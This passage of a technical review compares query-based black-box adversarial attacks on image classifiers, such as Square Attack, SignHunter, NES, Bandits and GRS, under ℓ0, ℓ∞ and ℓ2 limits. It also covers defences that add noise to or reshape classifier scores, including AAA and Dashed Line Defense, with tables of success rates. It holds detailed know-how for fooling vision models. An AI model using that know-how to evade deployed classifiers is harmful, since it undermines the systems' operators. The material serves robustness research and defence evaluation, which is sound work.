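The paper therefore measured how well real gradients predict the effect of changing a pixel. It stopped searches partway on 12 CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet networks, changed each remaining pixel in turn, and compared the actual change in the margin with the gradient's prediction. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. It was between −0.21 and 0.04 on the ImageNet networks, so the predictions there were nearly useless or misleading.

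Ranking pixels by gradient can even favour the wrong ones. On two CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist sparse attacks, pixels with a high gradient ranking tended to be worse choices than those with a low one. On two robust ImageNet networks, changing one of the top 0.1% of pixels should have lowered the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but it raised the margin by 0.02 to 0.05, which helped the classifier.

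Other uses of the gradient are more reliable. Once the attacker has chosen a pixel, the gradient's signs give the best of the eight corner colours in 26% to 36% of cases on the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 12.5% by chance. The gradient is also more useful for choosing which changed pixels to restore. On four robust ImageNet networks, its ranking of pixels to restore had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 with the true effects, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 for its ranking of new pixels to change.

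GRS uses the gradient in proportion to this reliability. It picks pixels at random but favours those with better gradient scores, weakly when adding pixels and more strongly when removing them. A pixel whose score for addition is two standard deviations better than average is about 1.6 times as likely to be added as an average pixel, while a similarly good candidate for removal is about 7.4 times as likely to be removed. The signs of the gradient determine each new pixel's colour. GRS then accepts the swap only if the measured margin falls, and doesn't propose a rejected pixel again until it has accepted another move or run out of pixels to try.

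Researchers usually test sparse robustness with sparse-AutoAttack, a counterpart of AutoAttack that combines two versions of sparse PGD with Sparse-RS. The table shows robust accuracy for six of the paper's 18 main settings, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. Each attack ran for 10,000 steps. GreedyPixel used the target's own gradient to order the pixels and could change only the first *k* in that order.

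| Network | *k* | Better sparse PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS | GreedyPixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normally trained | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-robust | 20 | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% | 49.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2-robust | 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse attacks | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% | 83.3% |
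| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50 | 50 | 10.5% | 9.5% | 7.6% | 7.7% | 34.1% |
| ImageNet, robust transformer | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% | 58.6% |

In 17 of the 18 settings, all but the ℓ2-robust network in the table, GRS at least matched the best single member of sparse-AutoAttack and was either stronger than the full ensemble or within one percentage point of it. It was significantly stronger than the ensemble in eight settings. GRS also needs less computation. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, each GRS step takes the equivalent of three forward passes, while the full ensemble can take up to seven. The comparison doesn't include BruSLe, so it doesn't show how much of GRS's advantage a black-box attack could recover by remembering which pixels had mattered.

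GreedyPixel does badly under a strict pixel limit even with the true gradient, although using the true gradient raised its success rate on ImageNet from 54.9% to 86.1% in its own paper. That test changed each value by only 4/255, about one sixty-fourth of the full range, and the gradient should be far more accurate for such small changes. GreedyPixel could also keep adding pixels in that test, whereas under a strict limit it can change only the *k* pixels at the top of its list, even if the list is misleading.

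The acceptance rule matters more than the gradient. On five CIFAR-10 settings, making GRS accept every move caused it to fail on 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points more of the images. Removing the gradient from an earlier version, so that it proposed random swaps like Sparse-RS, raised the failure rate by only 1.3 to 5.9 points. The gradient can help more on some networks. On the robust transformer, GRS beat Sparse-RS by 13.9 points, though each of its steps also required three times as much computation.

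A score-based attacker would need many queries to get this modest gain. Estimating a full gradient for a CIFAR-10 image by one-sided differences takes 3,073 queries, so a limit of 10,000 allows only three estimates and leaves fewer than 800 queries for testing swaps. Sparse-RS would use all 10,000 to test swaps. Rougher estimates take fewer queries, but they add errors to a gradient that, even when exact, is often a poor guide to which pixels to change.

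## Conditions that change the comparison: distance measure, masked gradients, model and surrogate

Search clearly outperforms gradient estimation under an ℓ∞ constraint, and by a larger margin under ℓ0. It is less well suited to an ℓ2 constraint. How the two compare also depends on the shape of the target's loss, the target's architecture, and whether the attacker has a similar network.

### Why vertices fit ℓ2 badly

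Under ℓ2, all the pixels share one budget, whereas ℓ∞ limits each pixel separately. An attacker can still search over signs alone by changing each of the $d$ pixel values by $\pm\epsilon/\sqrt d$, which gives the perturbation an ℓ2 length of ε. On a 28 × 28 MNIST image, a budget of 3 then allows a change of 3/28, or about 0.11, at every pixel. The same budget could turn nine black pixels white, but a search over signs excludes this perturbation because it changes every pixel by the same amount.

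A linear loss with gradient $g$ gives an idea of the cost. The best ℓ2 perturbation points along the gradient and raises the loss by $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. The best choice of signs raises it by $\epsilon\|g\|_1/\sqrt d$, where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. A perfect sign search therefore achieves this share of the possible increase:

$$\frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt d\,\|g\|_2}.$$

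If all the gradient entries have the same size, the share is 1. If they follow a normal distribution, it is about 0.80, which most attackers could accept. But if only 1% of the entries are nonzero, and those are equal in size, it falls to 0.1. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that successful ℓ2 perturbations tend to be localised, with large changes at some pixels and very small ones at many others.

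SignHunter searches over signs in this way, and it loses its advantage under ℓ2. Andriushchenko and colleagues left it out of their ℓ2 comparison on ImageNet because it had performed worse than Bandits in Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's own experiments in that setting. Bandits is not limited to signs, so its ℓ2 version can make the perturbation larger wherever its running estimate of the gradient is larger.

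### Moving the budget between patches

The ℓ2 version of Square Attack gives up vertices but keeps random search. It starts by covering the image with a 5 × 5 grid of patterned tiles, scaled so that the whole perturbation has length ε. Each step then works as follows:

1. Pick two squares of the current side length at random positions.
2. Erase the perturbation in the second square.
3. Add a new pattern to the perturbation in the first square, and scale the result up to use the length that the erased square has freed.
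4. Query the classifier, and keep the change if the margin loss falls.

Lengths combine as in Pythagoras' theorem, so if the perturbation in one colour channel has length 0.3 in the first square and 0.4 in the second, the first square ends up with length 0.5. The attacker also reuses any length lost to clipping at pixels close to black or white. Over many steps, the attacker concentrates the budget in the parts of the image where it does the most harm.

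The pattern has two halves of opposite sign, each strongest at its centre and weaker further out, whereas a single colour works under ℓ∞. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the contrast between the two halves saved queries.

The table shows results for three attacks on normally trained ImageNet networks, with ε = 5 and at most 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the failure rate, then the mean and median number of queries used by successful attacks.

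| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 9.8%, 1,486, 660 | 6.8%, 939, 392 | 10.2%, 511, 196 |
| SimBA with low-frequency waves | 35.5%, 651, 564 | 12.7%, 582, 467 | 7.9%, 452, 360 |
| Square Attack | 7.1%, 1,100, 385 | 0.7%, 616, 170 | 0.8%, 377, 109 |

SimBA has the lowest mean query count on two of the networks only because it fails on so many of the harder images. On the images for which all three attacks fooled Inception v3, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack averaged 352. The corresponding averages for ResNet-50 were 563 and 287.

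Square Attack still leads, but by much less than under ℓ∞. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, Bandits needs 1.3 times as many queries as Square Attack on Inception v3 and 2.3 times as many on ResNet-50. Under ℓ∞, the ratios are 5.6 and almost 12.

Some of this narrowing may come from the size of the budget rather than the distance measure. A perturbation at a vertex of the ℓ∞ box with ε = 0.05 has a Euclidean length of about 26 on an Inception v3 image, five times the length allowed here. The parsimonious attack's saving over Bandits also shrank when the ℓ∞ budget was reduced.

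### Masked gradients

A network has masked gradients when its slope at a point is a poor guide to the effect of larger changes to the input. Adversarial examples still exist nearby, but an attack that follows the slope doesn't find them, so the network looks more robust than it is. Gradient estimation has the same problem because it approximates the same slope.

Suppose, for example, that a defence rounds every pixel value to one of 16 evenly spaced levels before classifying the image. The output then changes only when a value crosses a boundary between two levels, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The boundaries are 0.067 apart, so about 99.7% of ZOO's tiny probes cross none, while flipping a pixel's perturbation from −0.05 to +0.05 always crosses at least one.

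Masking is usually less complete in practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the MNIST network that Mądry's group had adversarially trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. They attacked it under ℓ2, where earlier work had shown that masking makes PGD ineffective. The table gives robust accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. Each of the four black-box attacks had 10,000 queries.

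| ℓ2 budget | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 100 starts | SignHunter | SimBA | Bandits | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 95.9% | 87.6% | 80.1% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 94.9% | 75.8% | 32.4% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 93.8% | 58.1% | 12.5% | 0.6% |

At a budget of 2.5, a single run of Square Attack shows that the network has almost no ℓ2 robustness, whereas a single run of PGD would suggest that it withstands attack on more than two thirds of the images. A hundred PGD restarts lower this share considerably, presumably because some of the starting points lie where the gradient is informative, but it is still 36.0%.

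The other two search methods do worse than Bandits, which estimates gradients. SignHunter had little chance of success because, even at a budget of 3, it can change each pixel by only 0.11, well inside the 0.3 range that the network had learned to resist. The strongest known attacks with the full 0.3 leave this network with about 88% accuracy, so no search over equal-sized changes of 0.11 could be expected to lower it much further. SimBA can make its changes anywhere in the image, but it adds them in small steps and can't undo any of them.

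### Why avoiding gradients isn't enough

Tests of two other defences show that the problem in the ℓ2 result on MNIST also occurs under ℓ∞, where SignHunter can use its full range. Clean logit pairing trains a network to give similar raw scores to randomly paired images, and logit squeezing trains it to keep its raw scores small. Other researchers had already broken both defences, but they needed up to 10,000 restarts of PGD. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack once per image, with up to 20,000 queries. The fourth-to-last column in the table is for PGD with 10,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10.

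| Network (ℓ∞ budget) | PGD, 1 start | PGD, many starts | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit pairing (0.3) | 62.4% | 4.1% | 33.3% | 62.1% | 6.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing (0.3) | 70.6% | 5.0% | 37.3% | 65.7% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, logit pairing (16/255) | 2.8% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing (16/255) | 27.0% | 1.7% | 27.7% | 13.2% | 7.2% |

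On the two MNIST networks, SignHunter barely outperforms a single run of PGD, although it fooled an undefended MNIST network on every image in about 11 queries. Its fixed order of groups may lead it into a local optimum. The flaw in its second pass may also matter, because a complete pass over 784 pixels takes at most 2,048 queries, after which the search leaves the vertices. On CIFAR-10 with logit pairing, where one run of PGD succeeds on nearly every image, SignHunter slightly outperforms Square Attack.

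A search learns about the loss only at the distance of its own moves. If the loss is flat over that distance too, or if every available move makes things worse, avoiding gradients brings no benefit. Square Attack has two advantages here: it makes large changes, and it can overwrite them later. Bandits sits between the extremes because it looks some distance along a direction and combines the results of many rounds, so it depends less on the slope at any one point. (A defence can also tamper with the scores themselves, which affects every attack that compares them.)

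Repeated runs make random search stronger as well. With 50 runs of 20,000 queries each, Square Attack reduced the accuracy of the Mądry group's MNIST network to 88.25% under ℓ∞, close to the 88.13% of the best white-box attack. It reduced the accuracy of a network trained with TRADES, another form of adversarial training, to 92.58%, below the previous white-box record of 93.33%. An image that survives all 50 runs takes a million queries, which is practical for researchers testing their own network but not for an attacker who pays for each query.

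### How the target network matters

Most of the comparisons so far involve networks designed between 2014 and 2016. Zheng and colleagues used a common code base to run 16 score-based attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, under both ℓ∞ (ε = 0.03) and ℓ2 (ε = 3) limits. Their targets included ConvNeXt, a more modern convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates each patch to all the others.

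These two networks were harder to fool than ResNet-50 and VGG-19 for most attacks. The older Inception v3 was about as hard as the two newer networks, and sometimes harder, for attacks including Bandits and the parsimonious attack. Results on Inception v3 alone can therefore make Bandits and the parsimonious attack look weaker than they would on ResNet-50.

Zheng and colleagues measure difficulty by dividing the mean number of queries in successful attacks by the success rate. This ratio greatly understates how many queries failed attacks use. An attack that succeeds on 50% of images with a mean of 500 queries has a ratio of 1,000, and so does one that succeeds on 90% with a mean of 900. If failed attempts run to a limit of 10,000 queries, the first attack uses 10,500 queries for each image it fools, and the second about 2,000. The claim that ConvNeXt and ViT are harder to attack probably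 holds under a better measure, since most attacks needed more queries on them and succeeded less often.

The reason is less certain. Zheng and colleagues plotted the regions that each network assigns to different classes around three randomly chosen images. The regions looked fragmented for ResNet-50 and VGG-19, and more continuous for the other networks. An image surrounded by many small regions is close to some wrong class, which makes an untargeted attack easier. But the newer networks are also more accurate, at 83.6% for ConvNeXt and 81.1% for ViT-B/16 compared with 76.1% for ResNet-50, and they may classify a typical image with a larger margin. Margins also vary between images, and images far from any boundary were hard for every attack.

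Zheng and colleagues resized the ImageNet images to widths between 32 and 400 pixels and found that all the attacks failed more often on small images. The linear argument predicts this for ℓ∞, because the attacker has fewer small changes to add up when an image has fewer pixels.

By contrast, the ranking of the attacks did not change with the choice of images when Zheng and colleagues tested five random sets of 1,000, each with one image per class.

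### Query limits and perturbation budgets in one benchmark

Among the attacks that use no surrogate, Square Attack and SignHunter had the fastest-rising success rates on ResNet-50. Almost every untargeted attack had a high success rate by 10,000 queries, so the choice of attack matters most when the query limit is well below that.

The size of the perturbation also matters, and at either extreme it affects the result more than the choice of method does. At 32/255, every score-based attack except NES fooled ResNet-50 on all the images, and NES fooled it on 79%. At 1/255, the parsimonious attack succeeded on 27% of images and Square Attack on 31%, which no attack exceeded, even with a surrogate.

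Zheng and colleagues also compared label-only attacks. In their untargeted ℓ∞ test, random search again needed fewer queries than gradient estimation, so its advantage under ℓ∞ doesn't depend on having detailed scores.

### What a surrogate adds

The strongest attacks in the benchmark use a surrogate model. Five of the 16 score-based attacks do so. Zheng and colleagues rank one of these, MCG, first in both untargeted and targeted attacks, with another, PRGF, close behind.

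Surrogates help because networks trained on the same task tend to share weaknesses. The attacker can compute the surrogate's gradient without querying the target. A surrogate gradient with a cosine similarity of only 0.1 to the target's gradient captures 1% of the latter's squared length. On an Inception v3 image, an NES attacker would have to probe about 2,700 random directions to capture as much, which takes about 5,400 queries.

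The attacks use this prior information in different ways. When PRGF estimates the target's gradient, it favours directions close to the surrogate's gradient. CG-Attack uses a surrogate to learn the distribution of successful perturbations for a given image, then samples candidates from that distribution. MCG uses what it has learned from both other images and other models.

BASES is closer to discrete search. The attacker assigns a weight to each of perhaps 20 surrogates. A white-box attack on the weighted collection produces a perturbation, and a query shows how well it works on the target. The attacker then raises or lowers one weight at a time and keeps whichever change helps. Searching over 20 weights needs far fewer queries than searching over 268,203 pixel values. The success of surrogates does not favour gradient estimation over search, since an attacker can equally well use them to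 choose or order the moves of a search, as GreedyPixel does.

How much a surrogate helps depends on how closely it resembles the target. The online leaderboard of BlackboxBench, the project behind this benchmark, lists how often perturbations made on a surrogate fool CIFAR-10 networks without any queries. With PGD, they fooled a VGG-19 on 98.6% of images, an Inception v3 on 42.1%, a PyramidNet on 12.6% and an adversarially trained wide ResNet on 4.4%. The VGG-19 figure is so high that this network was probably the surrogate itself.

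How well perturbations transfer between networks depends more on training than on architecture. Zheng and colleagues found that they transferred well between ConvNeXt and Swin, a kind of transformer, despite the very different designs, but very poorly between normally trained and adversarially trained networks. An attacker facing a defended target therefore needs a surrogate with similar defences. Queries can make up for some of the mismatch. In targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries, MCG's success rate was only 10% to 15% lower on defended networks than on an ordinary ResNet-50.

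*TransferBench* (2025) argues that published tests of attacks built on several surrogates are systematically too optimistic, because they pay too little attention to the choice of surrogates, to robust targets, and to whether the attack needs to query the target at all. Its framework covers 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Benchmarks that use public ImageNet networks are likely to have the same bias, because the attacker can download many networks similar to the target. There may be no similar network for a company's private classifier, trained on its own images and classes. Without a suitable surrogate, the attacker has to use surrogate-free methods such as Square Attack and SignHunter. Andriushchenko and colleagues also point out that query counts leave out the computation needed to train a surrogate.

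### General-purpose optimisers

Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, tried seven off-the-shelf search methods that each improve a population of candidates. They first asked whether the problem has many local optima, since a simple local search would be enough if it didn't.

Zarzecki and Arabas's local search raises one randomly chosen pixel value at a time and keeps the change unless the objective gets worse. Once the classifier is wrong, the search goes through the changed values one by one and reduces each as far as it can without restoring the correct label. Runs with different random seeds produced different perturbations of varying quality, and they conclude that the problem has many local optima.

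The experiment doesn't quite show that, because a linear classifier would give the same result. Suppose the classifier fails once the changes at four equally influential pixels add up to 1. One run might raise the first two pixels by 0.5 each, and another the last two. Reducing any of these changes would restore the correct label, so both runs stop, with perturbations of length 0.71. Yet there is only one shortest perturbation, which raises all four pixels by 0.25 and has length 0.5. The results do show that many different perturbations can fool a network, which helps any search that needs only one of them.

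The population methods had 500 candidates and ran for up to 500 generations, so each run could use up to 250,000 queries. They could change each pixel value by any amount between −ε and +ε. Their objective combined the cross-entropy with a penalty on the perturbation's length. The table gives success rates for a small penalty weight of 0.1. The percentages imply that the tests used 77 CIFAR-10 images and 20 ImageNet images, so small differences between the rates mean little.

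| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.2 | ImageNet, ε = 0.1 | ImageNet, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61.0% | 97.4% | 90% | 100% |
| Differential evolution | 59.7% | 74.0% | 80% | 100% |
| JADE (adaptive differential evolution) | 50.6% | 81.8% | 80% | 100% |
| SHADE (adaptive differential evolution) | 40.3% | 89.6% | 80% | 95% |
| SADE (adaptive differential evolution) | 37.7% | 66.2% | 80% | 100% |
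| Grey Wolf Optimizer | 32.5% | 62.3% | 90% | 100% |
| INFO (weighted averages of candidates) | 26.0% | 53.2% | 50% | 85% |

These are weak results for such large perturbations. SignHunter fooled another normally trained CIFAR-10 network on 93% of images at ε = 0.047, with a mean of 121 queries. Zarzecki and Arabas didn't run Square Attack or any gradient estimator on their own networks, so the size of the gap is uncertain. At ε = 0.01, their methods failed on every ImageNet image and nearly every CIFAR-10 image.

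Without the length penalty, the methods barely searched. Every success on CIFAR-10 has a recorded time of exactly 1.0. The paper gives the unit as queries, but generations is much more likely, because each round has 500 candidates. If so, every success came in the first generation, when the candidates were still close to random noise, and later generations added none. Adding the penalty raised differential evolution's success rate at ε = 0.1 from 28.6% to 59.7%. A preference for shorter perturbations shouldn't make it easier to fool a network, so the default settings, which Zarzecki and Arabas did not tune, may have suited one objective better than the other.

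The main weakness of these methods is probably that they treat each pixel value as a separate variable. The changes at neighbouring pixels therefore mostly cancel each other out. Meunier and colleagues also used an evolutionary method with continuous changes, but applied it to tiles and fooled Inception v3 on 99.2% of images at ε = 0.05.

Making a perturbation larger doesn't compensate for a poor pattern. In the CIFAR-10 test at ε = 0.1, the Grey Wolf Optimizer's successful perturbations had a typical size of 0.089 per value, close to the vertices. The genetic algorithm's successful perturbations had a typical size of only 0.057, about the same as the random noise it started from, but the genetic algorithm succeeded on nearly twice as many images.

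### Estimators and search inside a diffusion model

Gradient estimation can still perform better if the attacker doesn't search over pixels. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) puts six score-based attacks into one pipeline built on Stable Diffusion. This image generator represents each picture as a compressed code, called a latent, and removes noise from it step by step.

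The attacker converts the original image into a partly noisy latent, which the generator restores in five steps. Before the first step and after each one, a score-based attack gets a fixed number of queries to adjust the latent. Each adjustment can change any number in the latent by at most 0.1. There is no limit on how much the pixels of the finished image can differ from the original, so the results aren't comparable with those of ordinary ℓ∞ attacks. The table shows the average accuracy of 11 ImageNet networks, which was 89.4% on the original images.

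| Attack | Up to 360 queries per image | Up to 720 queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| ZO-SignSGD | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| SignHunter | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| NES | 24.2% | 12.6% |
| Bandits | 26.6% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | 37.7% | 24.1% |
| SimBA | 79.6% | 70.8% |

This nearly reverses the usual ranking. NES, the weakest of the established attacks on pixels, clearly beats Square Attack. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the latent each attack changes at once. NES, ZO-SignSGD and SignHunter test changes to the whole latent in every query, while Square Attack tests changes to a small window and SimBA to a single number. SignHunter's strong result supports this explanation over one based only on whether an attack uses search or gradient estimation.

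The pipeline also removes much of what makes Square Attack efficient. Its squares suit the way convolutional filters process pixels, and there is no obvious reason they should suit a latent. With only 60 or 120 queries per step, it has little chance to correct poor choices before the generator changes the latent again. An estimator can change every number in the latent after 30 queries, even if its estimate is rough. Chen and colleagues took each attack's settings from BlackboxBench, where they had been chosen for pixels, and better settings might narrow the gap.

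The ranking of attacks also changes between networks. With 360 queries, NES reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 22.4% and Bandits reduced it to 28.2%, but on ViT-B Bandits was stronger, leaving 24.1% accuracy compared with 28.1% for NES. ConvNeXt was much harder to attack than ResNet-50 for all six attacks, as in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. ViT-B was only slightly harder than ResNet-50 for ZO-SignSGD, and slightly easier for Square Attack.

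## When the classifier's scores are noisy or altered

The query counts so far assume that the classifier returns its true scores. A defender who runs the service can add random noise to the scores or reshape them so that a change that helps the attack appears to hurt it. Most users hardly notice because they only need the top label. Gradient estimation and discrete search both rely on comparing scores, so false scores make both less effective.

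### What noise does to a comparison

Suppose every reported loss carries independent random noise of typical size *s*. The difference between two losses then carries noise of about $\sqrt2\,s$. NES, which probes in opposite random directions, divides this difference by twice the probe size σ, so its estimate of the slope has an error of size

$$\frac{\sqrt2\,s}{2\sigma}=\frac{s}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}.$$

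Halving the probe doubles the error. A search doesn't divide by anything, because it only needs to know which of two losses is lower. If a flip from −ε to +ε truly changes the loss by Δ, and the noise follows a bell curve, the search decides wrongly with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\Delta|}{\sqrt2\,s}\right),$$

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. This is 50% when the flip has no effect, 24% when Δ is as large as *s*, and under 2% when it is three times as large.

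A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the loss is linear and every gradient entry has size 0.07, with the same sign throughout each small block, the gradient's length is 3.9. If the defender adds Gaussian noise of 0.01 to every pixel value before classifying the image, the loss varies by 0.01 × 3.9, or about 0.04. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, measured the same average variation on real CIFAR-10 images, although their loss was a margin between probabilities. The table assumes a perturbation budget of 0.05, so each flip changes a value by 0.1.

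| Comparison | Typical difference in loss | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| NES, probe size 0.001 | 0.008 | 46% |
| NES, probe size 0.01 | 0.08 | 20% |
| Flip of one value | 0.007 | 45% |
| Flip of a 2 × 2 block | 0.028 | 30% |
| Flip of a 4 × 4 block | 0.11 | 2% |
| Flip of an 8 × 8 block | 0.45 | almost none |

With the smaller probe, NES's estimate of the slope has an error of about 27, while the slope itself is typically 3.9. A combinatorial search that flips single values does no better. The search gains its advantage by flipping whole blocks, and that advantage shrinks when the gradient changes sign inside a block. If the gradient had one sign for 36 of the 64 values in an 8 × 8 block and the opposite sign for the other 28, flipping the block would change the loss by only 0.056, and the search would decide wrongly 15% of the time.

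Either kind of attacker can repeat each query and average the scores. Averaging *r* scores divides the noise by $\sqrt r$ but multiplies the number of queries by *r*. NES with the smaller probe needs 50 repetitions to reduce the noise to the size of its signal. A search over 2 × 2 blocks needs four repetitions to cut its wrong decisions from 30% to 15%.

NES combines many directions before it moves, so one inaccurate reading has less effect, whereas a combinatorial search acts on each comparison. If the search stores the lowest loss seen so far, a single reading that is too low by chance can make it reject real improvements for a long time.

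### Random noise on the input

Byun and colleagues tested this defence on an ImageNet ResNet-50 under an ℓ2 constraint, with up to 20,000 queries. Noise of 0.001 reduced Bandits' success rate from 98.4% to 8.4%, but SimBA's success rate with low-frequency waves fell only from 95.2% to 68.4%. With noise of 0.01, Bandits succeeded on 16.4% of images and SimBA on 10.4%. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell from 76.1% to 75.5% at the higher noise level and hardly changed at the lower one.

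They also argue that averaging can't fully recover the original score, because a network's average output over noisy images differs from its output on the clean one. One of their examples is the sum of squared pixel values. On average, though, noise raises this sum by the same amount for every image, so the increase cancels when the attacker compares two images.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) analysed both gradient estimation and search in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. For gradient estimation, their upper bound on the number of queries grows with the square of ν/σ + 0.71, where ν is the size of the defender's noise. With ν = 0.02 and σ = 0.001, the bound is almost 860 times as large as without noise. For search, they bound the probability of a wrong decision by a quantity proportional to ν/|Δ|. Both are upper bounds, but a defender would need lower bounds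 to be sure of slowing an attack, as Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) point out in *Dashed Line Defense*.

Qin and colleagues' experiments are more informative. The table gives success rates against input noise of 0.02, with 10,000 queries and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. The "single" attackers ignored the defence, and the "averaged" ones used ten queries for each comparison. The "tuned" results come from a separate test in which attackers adjusted the probe size and the number of repetitions.

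| Attack | CIFAR-10: single, averaged, tuned | ImageNet: single, averaged, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 52%, 56%, 95% | 24%, 22%, 76% |
| ZO-SignSGD | 51%, 58%, 86% | 18%, 14%, 67% |
| Bandits | 30%, 46%, 52% | 40%, 51%, 46% |
| Square Attack | 70%, 88%, 88% | 65%, 83%, 90% |
| SignHunter | 63%, 81%, 77% | 47%, 57%, 69% |
| Parsimonious | 28%, 21%, 31% | 33%, 31%, 46% |

When attackers ignored the noise, Square Attack and SignHunter held up better than all three gradient estimators, but the parsimonious attack had the lowest success rate on CIFAR-10. Its blocks there are at most 4 × 4 pixels, and under noise the block with the largest recorded gain is often just the one whose gain was most overestimated. Averaging over repeated queries made the attack even weaker, probably because its sweeps over the blocks then used up the query limit.

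After tuning, NES became the most successful attack on CIFAR-10, and its success rate on ImageNet was about three times as high as in the untuned test. However, raising NES's probe size from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet increased its failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%. In the tuned test, the noise reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 96.6% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.9% to 73.0% on ImageNet.

### Scores that point the wrong way

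A defender can also alter the scores after classification without changing the label. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced such a defence, AAA, which divides the margin loss into intervals and reverses the trend inside each. With intervals six units wide, a true margin of 5 appears as 1 and a true margin of 4 appears as 2, so an attacker who lowers the true margin sees it rise. The reversal misleads both a gradient estimator that uses small probes and a search, unless a single move reaches the next interval. AAA has no randomness, so averaging repeated queries doesn't help the attacker.

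On a CIFAR-10 network, AAA kept accuracy at 80.6% under Square Attack with 2,500 queries and perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with 67.4% for adversarial training, the best earlier defence. AAA can also improve calibration, which is how closely a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. The protection against attack depends on the attacker not knowing about the defence. *Random Logit Scaling* reports that adapting Square Attack to a smoother version of AAA raised the attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 network from 45.8% to 81.4%.

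### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues published their defence in February 2026 in response to this weakness. It also divides the margin into intervals six units wide, but it cuts each interval into strips 0.12 wide that alternate between two rules. As the true margin falls, the reported margin falls under one rule and rises under the other. In the lowest interval, the defence reports a true margin $M$ as $1.8+0.7M$ in some strips and $1.8-0.3M$ in the others.

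A true margin of 3.05 falls in a strip where the second rule applies, so it is reported as 0.89. If the attacker lowers the true margin to 2.95, the reported value jumps to 3.87. At 2.80 the reported value is 0.96, still higher than 0.89. Every further reduction within the interval looks worse than the starting point, so an ordinary search stops at 3.05 unless a single move takes the true margin past zero.

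Fu and colleagues tested the defence on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, with ε = 0.05 and 2,500 queries. The table first gives accuracy under the ordinary Square Attack, where the attacker doesn't know about the defence. It then gives accuracy under the most effective of the four versions they tried, three of which were adapted to defences.

| Defence | WideResNet-50 | RegNet-Y | MaxViT-T (transformer-based) |
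|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6%, 1.6% | 3.1%, 3.1% | 15.1%, 15.1% |
| Input noise of 0.02 | 53.3%, 53.1% | 53.8%, 53.8% | 73.0%, 73.0% |
| AAA, original version | 73.4%, 22.2% | 79.9%, 17.5% | 91.9%, 40.6% |
| AAA, smoother version | 52.4%, 36.8% | 61.7%, 41.5% | 70.5%, 56.3% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 72.3%, 60.9% | 76.4%, 66.3% | 91.0%, 81.4% |

The original AAA does slightly better against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, but Dashed Line Defense's performance drops far less when the attacker adapts. The defenders designed the adapted attacks themselves, so another attacker might find a better one.

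The paper also proves that an ordinary search rarely succeeds against a randomised version of the defence, even with unlimited queries, if the starting margin is at least six. Large moves again help the attacker. The chance of success is at most 3% if no move can change the margin by more than 1, but the limit rises to 25% if moves can change it by up to 2.

The experiments don't include any gradient estimator. Fu and colleagues left out Bandits and SignHunter because both were too weak in preliminary tests to give meaningful results. The formula suggests that an estimator with very small probes would get the right direction in about half the strips and the opposite direction in the others, with sudden jumps between strips.

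The defence never changes a label, so accuracy on ordinary images stays the same. But the reported margin can differ from the true one by up to six units, which makes it a poor guide to the classifier's confidence. Fu and colleagues don't report a calibration error.

### Random Logit Scaling

*Random Logit Scaling*, from July 2026, describes a simpler defence. For every query, the defender multiplies all the raw scores by one random positive number, drawn evenly from a range such as 0.5 to 10 or 0.5 to 1,000. This keeps the classes in the same order but changes the gaps between their scores. If two classes have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, a factor of 0.5 changes them to 0.55 and 0.45, while a factor of 10 changes them to 0.98 and 0.02.

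The table shows success rates with 10,000 queries and ε = 0.05. The attackers here were unaware of the defences, and the scaling factors ranged from 0.5 to 1,000.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: no defence, input noise of 0.02, scaling | ImageNet, ResNet-50: no defence, input noise of 0.02, scaling |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.5%, 88.4%, 73.0% | 99.3%, 83.8%, 56.9% |
| ZO-SignSGD | 94.6%, 75.5%, 65.4% | 79.2%, 67.6%, 48.5% |
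| Bandits | 100%, 54.9%, 1.6% | 99.6%, 53.3%, 27.5% |
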